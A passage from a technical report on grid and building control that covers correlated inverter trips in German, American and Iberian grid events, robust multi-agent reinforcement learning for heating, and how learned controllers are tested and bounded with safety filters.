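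By the end of 2011, Germany had about 25 GW of solar capacity, most of it on the low-voltage network. The continental grid held about 3 GW of fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of generation. On a sunny day, a modest rise in frequency could have disconnected several times that much solar generation within moments, turning a surplus into a severe shortage. Such a rise had occurred in November 2006, when the continental grid split into three parts and the frequency in the north-eastern part went above 51 Hz, according to the investigation by UCTE, the European operators' association of the time.

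In this case the inverters would have followed their rule exactly, but the rule was based on a wrong assumption about how many inverters there would be. A 2012 German ordinance on power system stability led to changes at roughly 315,000 existing installations. Newer rules make inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises above 50.2 Hz, so they no longer all disconnect at once.

A shared threshold is worse than many separate faults because it can disconnect every plant at once. Suppose 1,000 solar plants of 1 MW each have a 5% chance of disconnecting wrongly during a disturbance. If the errors are independent, the grid loses about 50 MW, and a loss above 80 MW is very unlikely. If all the plants share one error that has a 5% chance of appearing, the average loss is still 50 MW, but the grid loses nothing in 19 disturbances out of 20 and all 1,000 MW in the other. A grid operator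 can plan for a routine loss of 50 MW much more easily than for a rare loss of 1,000 MW.

Under the coordination loss measure, this failure counts as agents acting in unison. One inverter that disconnects at 50.2 Hz does no noticeable harm, but the whole fleet disconnecting at once can cause a blackout. Unlike the five-inverter example, this failure requires no feedback between the devices, only that they follow the same rule and receive the same signal.

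### Faults that solar plants misread in California and Texas

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire, a wildfire in southern California, caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines. After one of them, solar plants lost about 1,200 MW of output, even though protection equipment had cleared the fault normally in less than a tenth of a second. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated with its western regional organisation and published a report in 2017.

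The report traced about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that mismeasured the grid's frequency. The fault briefly distorted the voltage wave, and inverters that calculated frequency from a very short piece of it got a value below 57 Hz and disconnected immediately. The true frequency stayed above 59.8 Hz, close to the normal 60 Hz.

Another 450 MW or so was lost to momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while its voltage is outside a set range. The inverters were following their settings, but grid planners had expected solar plants to keep operating through a fault of this kind, and their models generally did not include momentary cessation.

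Adding a delay before inverters disconnect for low frequency fixed the first problem. When the Canyon 2 Fire caused more short circuits in the same region in October 2017, NERC found no further false frequency trips. The grid still lost about 900 MW of solar output, because of momentary cessation and disconnection in response to very brief high voltages. The delay had corrected one shared error but not these others, and their importance was not clear until the October faults.

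The losses near Odessa, Texas, had more varied causes. On 9 May 2021, a fault at a gas-fired power station led to the loss of 1,112 MW of output from solar plants that had no faults themselves. The table groups the causes that NERC and its Texas regional organisation identified.

| Cause of the lost solar output | Loss (MW) |
|---|---|
| Inverters lost synchronism with the grid's voltage wave | 389 |
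| Inverters disconnected because of high voltage | 269 |
| Momentary cessation | 153 |
| Protection on the plants' internal lines responded to high voltage | 147 |
| Inverters or internal lines disconnected because of low frequency | 69 |
| Unknown or not analysed | 85 |

One fault exposed many different weaknesses at once in plants with different equipment, so no single threshold explains this event. A varied fleet therefore gives only limited protection if nobody has tested each type of device against the same disturbance.

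A larger event followed in the same area on 4 June 2022. Solar plants lost 1,711 MW and conventional generators another 844 MW. The total of 2,555 MW was close to the largest sudden loss that Texas grid operators plan for, 2,750 MW. Some of the plants involved in the 2021 event were involved again, and their owners had not corrected all the problems that the first investigation found.

### The Iberian blackout

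The blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 came from rising voltage. The Spanish government's investigating committee reported in June 2025, and an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published a factual report that October. Both describe oscillations on the grid, followed by a rapid increase in voltage and a series of disconnections. The measures operators took to calm the oscillations also tended to raise the voltage, for example by changing power flows on the network.

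The plan for that day relied on conventional power stations to help control voltage by absorbing reactive power. According to the Spanish committee, several of them absorbed less than the rules required. The system operator had also scheduled only ten such stations for voltage control, and one became unavailable. Most wind and solar plants could not make up the difference because the rules required them to hold a fixed ratio between active and reactive power, so they did not absorb more when the voltage rose.

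Shortly after 12:32, generation began to disconnect in southern Spain. Plants in several provinces followed, and the grid lost more than 2 GW within about half a minute. Some plants disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage, but the Spanish committee judged that others disconnected improperly, before the voltage at their connection to the transmission grid had reached the permitted limit.

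A plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, and lines that carry less power tend to push the voltage up. The higher voltage then caused more plants to disconnect. As the frequency fell, automatic systems began to cut off customers, which is the normal defence against a shortage of generation, but removing demand also raises voltage. Within seconds the Iberian grid had separated from the rest of Europe and collapsed.

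The Spanish blackout is a real case of the growing deviation that the fourth step of the cascade argument requires. In the five-inverter example, voltage oscillated because the controllers responded to it too strongly, whereas in Spain many plants did not respond to voltage at all until it was high enough to disconnect them. The feedback loop ran mainly through protection equipment. A small modelling error was not its only cause, since the grid was already short of voltage control and some plants had not met their obligations. The blackout shows that coupling on a grid can turn a local loss into a general collapse, but it does not show whether a team of learned agents would start or stop one.

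### What NERC found in the models

The American disturbances led NERC to examine the models that plant owners supply for grid studies. In a 2024 alert on model quality, NERC reported that major disturbances since 2016 had involved the unexpected loss of roughly 15,000 MW of generation. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC could not reproduce them afterwards in its own studies using the owners' models. Planners using those models would therefore have missed the problems even if they had simulated the right fault.

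The trouble arose partly because models did not match the equipment on site. Some used generic values instead of the settings that technicians had installed, and others omitted the protection that disconnected the plant. The American energy regulator had already ordered NERC in 2023 to write binding standards covering the accuracy of these models. In May 2025, NERC issued a highest-level alert on the performance and modelling of inverter-based plants.

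Many grid studies use a simplified model that averages the three phases and omits the detailed shape of the voltage wave. Even with more accurate settings, such a model can't reproduce an inverter misreading a distorted wave. Engineers can instead use electromagnetic transient simulation, which follows the wave in very short time steps, but it takes far more computing time and needs detailed information from the manufacturer.

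The simulators used to train learned controllers usually contain even less detail. A steady-state program such as Grid2Op does not model the voltage waveform, so it cannot reproduce an inverter's misreading of it. The feeder environment of Wang, Xu and colleagues delivers whatever reactive power an agent requests within the inverter's capacity. On a real feeder, the inverter's own protection would still be active beneath the learned policy. If a fault made half the inverters stop supplying current, their agents would keep sending requests that had no effect, while the other agents would measure voltages that never occurred in training.

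## Training agents to withstand mismatch

Engineers can prepare a team of agents for some conditions the training simulator leaves out. They can fit the simulator more closely to the real system, vary it during training, or train the agents against the worst version they consider plausible.

### Fitting the simulator to measurements

System identification means estimating a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system. Engineers built the digital twins for the Syracuse and underfloor heating trials this way. It works well for correcting a wrong parameter, such as the heat loss of a wall, but the same measurements can fit two different buildings. For example, with the heating off overnight, a poorly insulated house that stores a lot of heat can cool at the same rate as a well-insulated house that stores little.

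| | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| Heat lost for each 1 °C between indoors and outdoors | 0.2 kW | 0.1 kW |
| Heat needed to warm the house by 1 °C | 8 kWh | 4 kWh |
| Cooling rate when it is 20 °C colder outside | 0.5 °C an hour | 0.5 °C an hour |
| Heat needed to hold the temperature steady | 4 kW | 2 kW |

The two houses cool identically, so the engineers can't tell from the overnight record which one they have. They would also need to meter the heat while the heating is on.

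A simulator for training a team of agents must also predict how heating one room affects the next. Records of normal operation may contain little information about this, because a conventional controller often heats every room at the same time each morning. Heating one room at a time for a few days would provide that information.

Fitting can't correct for something the simulator can't represent, such as the broken ceiling panels in Syracuse, and a fitted model goes out of date as the building or feeder changes. Boitel and Zhang (2026) also argue in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* that a learned controller that needs a highly accurate simulator offers little advantage over model predictive control, which can use the accurate model directly.

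### Varying the simulator

In domain randomisation, the training program draws new simulator parameters for each episode and doesn't include them in the agent's inputs. The agent learns a policy that does well on average across the draws. A policy with memory can also learn to infer the kind of building from how a room responds.

Boitel and Zhang applied this to a simulated room with a heat pump. They varied 25 parameters, including insulation, thermal mass and the settings of the local PID loop. The agent adjusted only the thermostat's setpoint. The table compares the agent's costs with those of other controllers. These costs combine energy, discomfort and running equipment at its limits. All the tests were simulated.

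| Where the agent ran | Compared with | Agent's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard room | Constant setpoint | 70.4% lower |
| Standard room | Agent that trained only on this room | 8.7% higher |
| Room with changed parameters | Constant setpoint | 60.1% lower |
| Room with changed parameters | Agent that trained only on the standard room | 51.4% lower |
| Room with changed parameters | Model predictive control with an exact model | 46.6% higher |
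| Three connected rooms | Constant setpoint | 67.9% lower |
| Three connected rooms | Model predictive control for each room | 14.5% higher |

Randomisation slightly worsened performance in the familiar room but saved about half in the changed one. However, the only changed room tested came from a perturbed copy of the training simulator. The smaller gap to model predictive control in the three-room test is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have handled the heat flow between rooms well or the room-by-room controllers may have handled it badly.

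If the range of training parameters is too narrow, the policy overfits, and if it is too broad, training becomes unstable. Boitel and Zhang adjust the range as training proceeds, favouring parameters that are physically plausible, that have rarely come up and that the current policy already handles fairly well. They penalise parameters if a constant setpoint would leave the room uncomfortable or if the equipment would often run at its limits. This keeps the training buildings realistic, but it would tend to exclude a building with a stuck valve or a broken panel.

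Engineers also have to decide which parameters vary together. In the earlier example of five inverters, the team became unstable when every inverter's effect on the others was 0.13 instead of 0.10. If the training program draws each of the 20 effects independently from 0.07 to 0.13, high and low values mostly cancel, and the loop gain stays near 0.9. It reaches 1 only if the 20 effects average about 0.125, which practically never happens. But if the program draws one value for all 20, to represent a shared error in reactance, the gain exceeds 1 in about one episode in 12. The agents then encounter growing oscillations in training and can learn to respond more gently.

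### Maximising the worst result

Because domain randomisation optimises an average, a rare but severe case may have little influence on the policy. Robust training instead looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over an uncertainty set, the collection of environments that the engineers consider possible. If V(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment P, and 𝒫 is the set, the aim is

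max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P) ]

Reinforcement learning usually calculates the value of an action with the Bellman equation, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what is likely to follow. The robust version uses the least favourable transition probabilities in the set:

Q(h, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ max over a′ of Q(h′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, h is the team's history of observations and actions, a is its joint action, and h′ and a′ are the history and joint action one step later. E_P is the average over what could happen next in environment P.

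Qu and colleagues use two kinds of set. In the contamination set, the simulator's probabilities P₀ hold with weight 1 − ρ, and anything at all may happen with weight ρ:

P = (1 − ρ)P₀ + ρν

where ν can be any probability distribution. The worst ν always leads to the state with the lowest value, V_min, so the robust equation becomes

Q(h, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [ (1 − ρ) × E_P₀[ max over a′ of Q(h′, a′) ] + ρ × V_min ]

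The total variation set allows up to ρ of the probability to move between outcomes. The most harmful change moves it from the best outcomes to the worst state.

The two sets can lead to different decisions. Suppose a room's agent can heat now or wait for sunshine, and both choices give the same immediate reward. In the simulator, waiting is equally likely to lead to a state worth 10 or a state worth 4, and heating always leads to a state worth 6.9. The worst possible state is worth 0, and ρ is 0.2. The table leaves out discounting.

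| Action | Expected value in the simulator | Worst case, contamination | Worst case, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 7.0 | 0.8 × 7.0 = 5.60 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.00 |
| Heat now | 6.9 | 0.8 × 6.9 = 5.52 | 0.8 × 6.9 = 5.52 |

Under a contamination set, the agent still waits, because the set reduces every action's expected future value by the same proportion and so does not penalise the riskier action. Under a total variation set, the agent heats now, because waiting depends on the outcome that the worst case removes.

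Contamination gives the future less weight, because it acts like a lower discount factor, γ(1 − ρ). Qu and colleagues chose a discount factor of about 0.997 so that their heating agents would look roughly a day ahead. A ρ of only 0.01 would shorten that to about six hours. An agent trained this way could heat less before an evening peak, even though a warm building is better protected if the simulator has overestimated its thermal mass.

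### Why a team needs one worst case

Value factorisation works only if the actions that the agents individually value most together form the team's best joint action. The three common methods enforce this condition differently:

- VDN adds the agents' values to get the team's value.
- QMIX combines them with a neural network in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's.
- QTRAN learns the team's value separately and trains the agents' values to agree with it about the best joint action.

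Robust training can violate the condition if each agent prepares for its own worst case. In a counterexample by Qu and colleagues, two agents each choose action 1 or action 2, and the real system follows either model A or model B. The next table shows the value of each pair of actions to the team.

| Agent 1's action, agent 2's action | Model A | Model B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
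| 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The safest choices are for both agents to take action 1 or both to take action 2, which guarantees 0.7. In each model, the team's values split exactly into a sum of individual values:

| Agent and action | Model A | Model B | That agent's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, action 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Agent 1, action 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
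| Agent 2, action 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2, action 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If each agent chooses its action by its own worst case, agent 1 takes action 2 and agent 2 takes action 1. This pair guarantees only 0.6. The agents undervalue the safe pairs because their worst cases cannot both occur. For example, when both take action 1, agent 1's worst case is 0.0, under model A, and agent 2's is 0.5, under model B. These sum to 0.5, but the pair is worth 0.7 in either model.

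Qu and colleagues solve this by giving all the agents the same worst-case environment. The method finds the joint action with the best guaranteed result for the team, identifies the environment that is worst for that action, and derives every agent's values from that environment.

The two-model example doesn't quite demonstrate the solution, however. The best pair in model A is action 2 with action 1, and in model B it is action 1 with action 2, so agents that share either model would still not choose a safe pair. The theory assumes a richer, "rectangular" set, in which transition probabilities can differ for each history and joint action. Such a set would include a third model with the values in the worst-case column, and agents sharing that model could agree that both should take action 1.

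In the third model, agent 1's better action depends on what agent 2 does, which the simple factorisations used by VDN and QMIX cannot represent. The guarantee therefore assumes that the worst-case environment has a valid factorisation.

Rectangular sets also make agents guard against impossible combinations. For example, they allow a feeder's reactance to change from one step to the next in response to the inverters' actions. The true reactance may be unknown, but it does not change in this way.

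### What the guarantee requires

If the real system lies in the uncertainty set, the robust value is a lower bound on what the team can achieve there. This guarantee is useful for infrastructure because it covers the worst case rather than the average. It applies to exactly calculated values, but a trained neural network only approximates them.

Requiring the set to contain the real system is a strict condition. Contamination and total variation sets measure differences in probability, so, as with the simulation lemma, a harmless error in a predicted temperature or voltage can count as a large mismatch. A set with a small ρ may therefore exclude the real system.

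The second condition, that the agents' combined observations reveal the full state, fails in a building with a problem that no agent can observe, such as a clogged filter. It holds by design in the building simulator that Qu and colleagues used, where the state consists of the room temperatures, the outdoor and ground temperatures, the sunshine and the heat from occupants. Even where the condition holds, the shared worst case depends on the whole team's history, which a single agent doesn't know once deployed.

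### The heating and cooling experiment

Qu and colleagues tested their method entirely in simulation, using SustainGym, a collection of simulators for energy systems. Each agent set the heat supplied to one zone of a building every five minutes, and each episode lasted a day. Each agent observed its own zone's temperature and the outside conditions, but not the other zones' temperatures. The shared reward penalised energy use and deviations from the target temperatures.

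The researchers trained the agents with weather from Tucson, Arizona, using days 1 to 200 of the data, then changed the conditions in three ways:

- For a change of climate, they used weather from Tampa, Honolulu, El Paso, Seattle and New York.
- For a change of season, they stayed in Tucson but used days 400 to 600.
- For both changes together, they used days 400 to 600 in New York.

The baselines were GroupDR, an existing robust method that learned from all six climates except New York, and the same factorisation methods without robust training. In the climate test, scores fell as conditions became less like Tucson's, but the new robust methods still scored higher than either baseline. The table gives average scores over five training runs for the other two tests. A score of 1 means no penalty, and 0 means a total penalty of 9,000.

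| Training | Season, VDN | Season, QMIX | Season, QTRAN | Both, VDN | Both, QMIX | Both, QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.508 | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |

With both changes, total variation training raised the scores by 9% to 42%. These percentages depend on the 9,000 used to scale the scores. The penalty itself improved by 33% for VDN, 8% for QMIX and 23% for QTRAN. Only the VDN improvement, at about three standard errors, is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. The other two are about one standard error or less.

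The choice of factorisation mattered as much as robust training. With both changes, ordinary QTRAN scored 0.654, higher than the robust versions of VDN and QMIX.

The seasonal change between training and testing may have been mild. If the days are numbered from 1 January and continue into a second year, training ran from January to mid-July and testing from early February to late August, so most of the test period fell in months that training had also covered. This would help explain why ordinary agents lost so little performance.

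The listed test conditions differ only in weather and location and do not include wrong wall insulation, delayed commands or failed sensors. The experiment also has no single controller for comparison, so it can't show whether robust training stops the cascade the researchers describe.

It is also unclear what the robust agents learned to guard against. To simplify the calculation, Qu and colleagues assume that the worst state's value, V_min, is zero, which removes it from the equation. But the building's reward is never positive, so unless the program shifts the rewards before training, the assumed worst value is actually the best possible one. The paper describes a shift only for the reported scores.

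With V_min removed, contamination training is the same as ordinary training with a lower discount factor. Some of its benefit might therefore come from an easier learning problem with a shorter horizon. Training ordinary agents with the same lower discount factor would test this. The shorter horizon probably doesn't explain all the gains, because total variation training, which also discards the best outcomes, did better than contamination training in all six columns.

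### How large the set should be

For the building, the researchers chose ρ by training in Tucson and checking the results in Tampa and Honolulu. Those two cities were therefore not fully independent tests, but New York was not used to choose ρ.

The published comparison of different values of ρ covers only a StarCraft battle with noise added to the agents' observations of enemy positions. As ρ increased, making the uncertainty set larger, the improvement in the win rate first rose and then fell, because large sets made the agents too cautious.

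Another of their examples shows how an uncertainty set that is too large removes useful information. In one model, the four joint actions are worth 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5. In a second, every action leads to the same state, worth 0.4. The worst case is then 0.4 for all four actions, so a robust team has no reason to prefer the one worth 1.0 in the first model. Qu and colleagues present the example as a benefit, because VDN can represent the worst-case values but not those of the first model. But the worst-case values are easy to represent because the agents' choices no longer affect them.

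### Robust Markov games and the need for data

Qu and colleagues study a team with one shared reward. In the more general robust Markov game, each agent has its own reward and evaluates a plan by its own worst case over an uncertainty set. Since their rewards may differ, the aim is an equilibrium rather than a single best plan.

In most recent work, researchers look for a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a coordinator recommends an action to each agent at each step, and no agent can improve its worst-case result by ignoring the recommendations. They prefer this to the better-known Nash equilibrium, in which agents choose independently, because a Nash equilibrium can take exponentially more data to learn.

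Theorists have mainly studied how many simulated transitions the agents need. A straightforward method samples every joint action in every state, so the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents. Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this growth the curse of multiagency.

In ordinary Markov games, an agent can sample its own actions while the others vary theirs, and learn from the average. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of why this fails for robust games. Suppose one joint action always leads to a state worth 0, another always leads to a state worth 1, and the other agents make the two equally likely. Suppose also that the uncertainty set allows half the probability to be moved.

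| Order of calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the worst case for each joint action (0 and 0.5), then average | 0.25 |
| Average the two joint actions first, then find the worst case | 0 |

Averaging first gives the wrong answer, so earlier methods estimated each joint action separately. Researchers have since found several ways to avoid this. Shi and colleagues changed the uncertainty set so that averaging first is correct by definition. Each agent considers changes to the average result of the others' behaviour, which the researchers argue is closer to how people deal with uncertainty about others. Jiao and Li, according to Wang, kept a separate set for each joint action but used contamination, for which averaging first or last gives the same answer.

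*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) extends the approach of Shi and colleagues to very large or infinite numbers of states. It describes each agent's situation with a limited number of features, and the amount of data needed grows with that number. Wang kept the total variation set for each joint action. His algorithm takes a batch of samples only for the joint actions that the agents choose, and all the agents learn from it. The average error from using a batch of n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, regardless of the number of states.

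| Result | Uncertainty set | Data grows with | For six agents with ten actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | Total variation, for each joint action | Product of the action counts | 1,000,000 |
| Jiao and Li | Contamination, for each joint action | Sum of the action counts | 60 |
| Shi and colleagues | Total variation, around the others' average behaviour | Sum of the action counts | 60 |
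| Gai and Shi | As for Shi and colleagues | Cube of the number of features | Depends on the features |
| Wang | Total variation, for each joint action | Largest single action count | 10 |

The last column is only one factor in the total. Wang's bound grows more slowly with the number of agents than the earlier bound for the same kind of set, but faster with episode length and the accuracy required. Take the feeder environment described earlier, with 240 steps per episode, ten settings per inverter, a ρ of 0.1 and an allowed error of 1 in a total reward of up to 240. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Wang's bound is the lower of the two only with nine or more inverters. With nine, it is about 8 × 10¹⁶ samples per state. The teams described earlier trained in this environment for only about 100,000 steps, but without such a guarantee.

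These results also depend on conditions that equipment in service may not meet. The methods in the table sample from a simulator that can start from any chosen state and action. The agents observe the full state, and a coordinator must keep sending them recommendations through a shared signal that inverters may not have. An equilibrium can also be a poor result for every agent, because it only requires that no agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

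### When caution discourages cooperation

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, argue that hedging against unreliable partners can make this problem worse. They study the Stag Hunt, a game where two players each choose between cooperating and playing safe. In one version, a player who cooperates earns 5 if the partner also cooperates and loses 5 if not. Playing safe earns 2 either way.

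If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperation earns 10q − 5 on average. This exceeds 2 when q is above 0.7. A cautious player subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, equal to β times the standard deviation of the reward:

10q − 5 − β × 10 × √(q(1 − q))

With β = 0.1, the player cooperates only when q is above about 0.74, and with larger β the threshold rises further. Playing safe carries no penalty because its reward never varies. (The paper's simplified formula gives a smaller rise, because it divides by the difference between the payoffs once too often.)

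A small fall in trust can then become self-fulfilling. While both players are learning, each tries some random actions. If these actions bring q below one player's threshold, that player cooperates less, which lowers the other player's estimate. Caution raises the threshold, so a smaller disturbance can start the decline.

Ganguly and colleagues propose applying caution to learning instead of to the reward. When a partner is unpredictable, their agents adjust their policies less after cooperating, so a few random refusals have less effect. The experimental support is inconsistent. In the main experiment, β = 1 did better than ordinary training, but in a test with heavy partner noise, it appears among the settings whose cooperation fell to about 50%. The paper also describes this setting as cautious in one place and risk-seeking in another. The argument about the threshold does not depend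 on these experiments.

Qu and colleagues report that robust training did not necessarily lower scores in the training climate and sometimes raised them. They suggest that it reduces errors caused by partial observability and by agents deciding separately. Boitel and Zhang, by contrast, found that their agent performed 8.7% worse in the familiar room, though they used domain randomisation instead of worst-case training.

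The two findings are compatible because they concern different risks. A player in the Stag Hunt doubts its partner and protects its own reward. The building agents share one reward and prepare for the same worst case in the building, so none of them has a reason to avoid actions that depend on a teammate. Their policies also stay fixed after deployment, so a bad day can't cause them to gradually learn to cooperate less.

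Total variation training could still discourage cooperation if the uncertainty lies in the environment. In the earlier heating example, it made the agent abandon the action with the higher average result because that result varied. It would likewise penalize a joint action that works very well on most days and badly on a few, and a larger ρ would increase the penalty.

The shared worst case also leaves out changes in the team, such as a thermostat replacing one of the agents. Preparing for unusual weather may not help the remaining agents cope with such a change, since Li and colleagues found that robustness to one kind of disturbance did not reliably carry over to another.

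## Testing and limiting controllers in safety-relevant infrastructure

Robust training protects a team of agents only against the mismatches that engineers include in it. Before the agents control heat or electricity that people depend on, engineers also need to estimate how often the team will fail and to limit the damage when it does.

### Why a good average is not enough

Most published results are averages, such as energy saved per day, and an average can hide rare failures. Suppose one controller cuts a building's heating costs by 10% every day, while another cuts them by 15% but leaves the building without heat on one day in 500. The second controller has the better average, and it has a 94% chance of completing a 30-day trial without a failure.

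Average survival times have a similar weakness. In the transmission grid benchmark described earlier, the best switching team kept the small grid running for an average of 79% of each four-week episode. A team that always failed after about 22 days would get this score, and so would a team that completed 79% of its episodes and failed immediately in the rest.

Failure-free trials do give a limit on the failure rate. If a team has a probability p of failing in each independent trial, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

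p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a team of controllers completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3% per trial. If each trial is a day, the test takes nearly three years, and the result is still compatible with about one failure a year. To show with the same confidence that the team fails at most once in ten years on average, engineers would need about 30 years without a failure.

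Testing in many buildings at once is faster, but the trials are not independent. Twenty buildings observed for 50 days provide 1,000 building-days, yet all 20 may share a cold spell, a software version and a network. A common approximation of the effective number of independent trials is the total number of trials divided by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of buildings and c is the correlation between their results on the same day.

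| Correlation between buildings | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate, per building per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

Counting decisions instead of days exaggerates the evidence even more. Eighteen agents that act every 15 minutes, as in Syracuse, make about 36,000 decisions in 21 days. If the decisions were independent and none failed, the bound would be below 0.01% per decision. Treating the same record as 21 daily trials gives a bound of 13% per day. Neither bound applies to conditions absent from the test, such as summer.

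The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The Syracuse results leave out days with communication errors, but for a hospital or a block of flats, a day when the heating system loses its controller is a failure whatever the cause.

Backups also help less when they can fail for the same reason as the main controller. Suppose a main controller and its backup each fail on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of days. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a bad software update, both fail on about 0.11% of days, or 11 times as often. A backup that runs a copy of the same policy network would repeat nearly all of the main controller's wrong decisions.

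### Five stages of testing

Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, recommend introducing learned controllers gradually. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers systems that control physical equipment, including building management systems. It advises operators to test first on infrastructure built for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. The table divides this process into five stages.

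| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second simulator | Dependence on a quirk of the training simulator, including some effects between agents | Simplifications that both simulators share |
| Hardware in the loop: a real device connected to a simulated building or grid | The device's delays, protection settings and communication errors | Effects between agents that the simulated part gets wrong |
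| Running without acting: agents receive live measurements while the existing controller stays in charge | Sensor errors, missing data and conditions absent from training | Every effect of the agents' actions, including effects on each other |
| Limited authority: a few agents act, or all of them act within narrow limits | How real equipment responds to the agents | Effects of larger actions or of more agents |
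| Full operation | Interaction between all the agents at full strength | Rare events, seasons not yet experienced and later changes to the system |

A second simulator can reveal a lot before any equipment is at risk, as the digital twin did for the small cars. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not need to be modelled. Agents affect each other physically, through air flow or voltage, so virtual controllers alone would not be enough to test their interaction.

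Hardware-in-the-loop testing would reveal an inverter that measures a distorted voltage wave incorrectly, provided the simulated grid produces that distortion. But engineers usually connect only one or a few real devices and simulate the rest. If the simulated lines between inverters have the wrong reactance, the test will repeat the training simulator's error.

Agents that run without acting cannot oscillate, because their requests never reach the equipment, but engineers can still use this stage to estimate the loop gain. They can measure how strongly each agent's requests change with voltage, then vary the reactive power of one real inverter at a time and measure how much the voltage changes at every bus. Multiplying the two responses gives the estimate.

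Limiting the agents' authority can hide or reveal a coordination failure, depending on how engineers do it. In the earlier example of five inverters, each inverter's effect on the others was 0.13 on the real feeder instead of the simulated 0.10. The table shows the factor by which a shared voltage deviation changes at each step as engineers switch on more agents.

| Active agents | Factor in the simulator | Factor on the real feeder |
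|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.63 |
| 3 | −0.70 | −0.76 |
| 4 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −1.02 |

If the engineers check only whether the voltage settles, the agents pass the first four tests and become unstable in the fifth. Measuring how quickly each voltage deviation fades lets the engineers detect the discrepancy with the simulation when only two or three agents are running, and predict the instability before switching on the last one.

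They could also activate all five agents at once but limit each to a tenth of its reactive power. In the earlier example, the inverters reached full reactive power at a deviation of 3%, so they would reach the reduced limits at 0.3%. The voltage would swing by only about 0.3%, which customers would not notice, but every inverter would visibly jump from one limit to the other at each step. The test may have to run for hours, because a deviation of 0.1% would take 55 steps, or almost three hours, to reach 0.3%. It could also miss the problem if the policy networks respond weakly to small deviations and strongly to large ones.

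Full operation does not end the need for testing, because the team needs another test whenever it grows.

### Bounds and safety filters

The simplest limit at run time is a fixed bound on each action. A building operator might let an agent choose any room temperature from 19 °C to 23 °C and reject everything else. Such a bound works without a model or a network connection. But bounds on individual agents may not limit their combined effect. The ten home batteries in the earlier example overloaded their transformer although each drew only 5 kW. A bound of 3 kW each would prevent this, but it would also slow charging when only one battery is empty.

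A safety filter is more flexible. It checks each action that an agent requests and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest one that should be safe. For voltage, it solves

minimise (a − a_requested)² over a, subject to v_min ≤ v̂(a) ≤ v_max

where v̂(a) is the voltage that the filter's model predicts after action a. A filter with a wrong model can therefore approve a harmful action. Suppose the voltage at a battery is 1.03, the limit is 1.05 and the battery wants to sell 5 kW to the grid. If the model predicts a rise of 0.004 per kilowatt, the filter approves all 5 kW. If the true rise is 0.006, the voltage reaches 1.06.

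With several agents, the limit can fail even when every filter has the correct value for its own battery. Suppose each kilowatt of a battery's output raises the voltage at that battery by 0.004 and at every other battery by 0.002. During a price peak, each agent tries to sell 5 kW. The filters act simultaneously, and each treats the other batteries' output as constant.

| Number of batteries | Voltage after the first step | What happens next |
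|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | The battery continues to supply 5 kW |
| 2 | 1.06 | Both cut back too far, then swing less each time and settle at 3.3 kW |
| 3 | 1.07 | All three stop, then all return to 5 kW, and the cycle repeats |

With three batteries, each filter measures an excess of 0.02 and calculates that its own battery must cut 5 kW to remove it. All three batteries then stop, the voltage falls back to 1.03, and every filter allows 5 kW again. The filters thus cause the kind of oscillation they should prevent, and the learned policies contribute only by requesting full power.

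A central filter would avoid this by calculating all the actions together. The program that scaled back the virtual power plant's resources in OpenDSS worked this way, but on a real feeder a central filter would need measurements and communication links that the agents were supposed to work without. A fixed share of 2.5 kW per battery would also be safe, though it would waste capacity when only one battery was selling. If the filters took turns, each could measure the effect of the previous change before acting, and the power would settle.

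A filter on one agent also affects the others. An agent trained to rely on its neighbour's full response gets less support when a filter limits that response. Engineers can include the same filters in the training simulator so that the agents learn with them in place.

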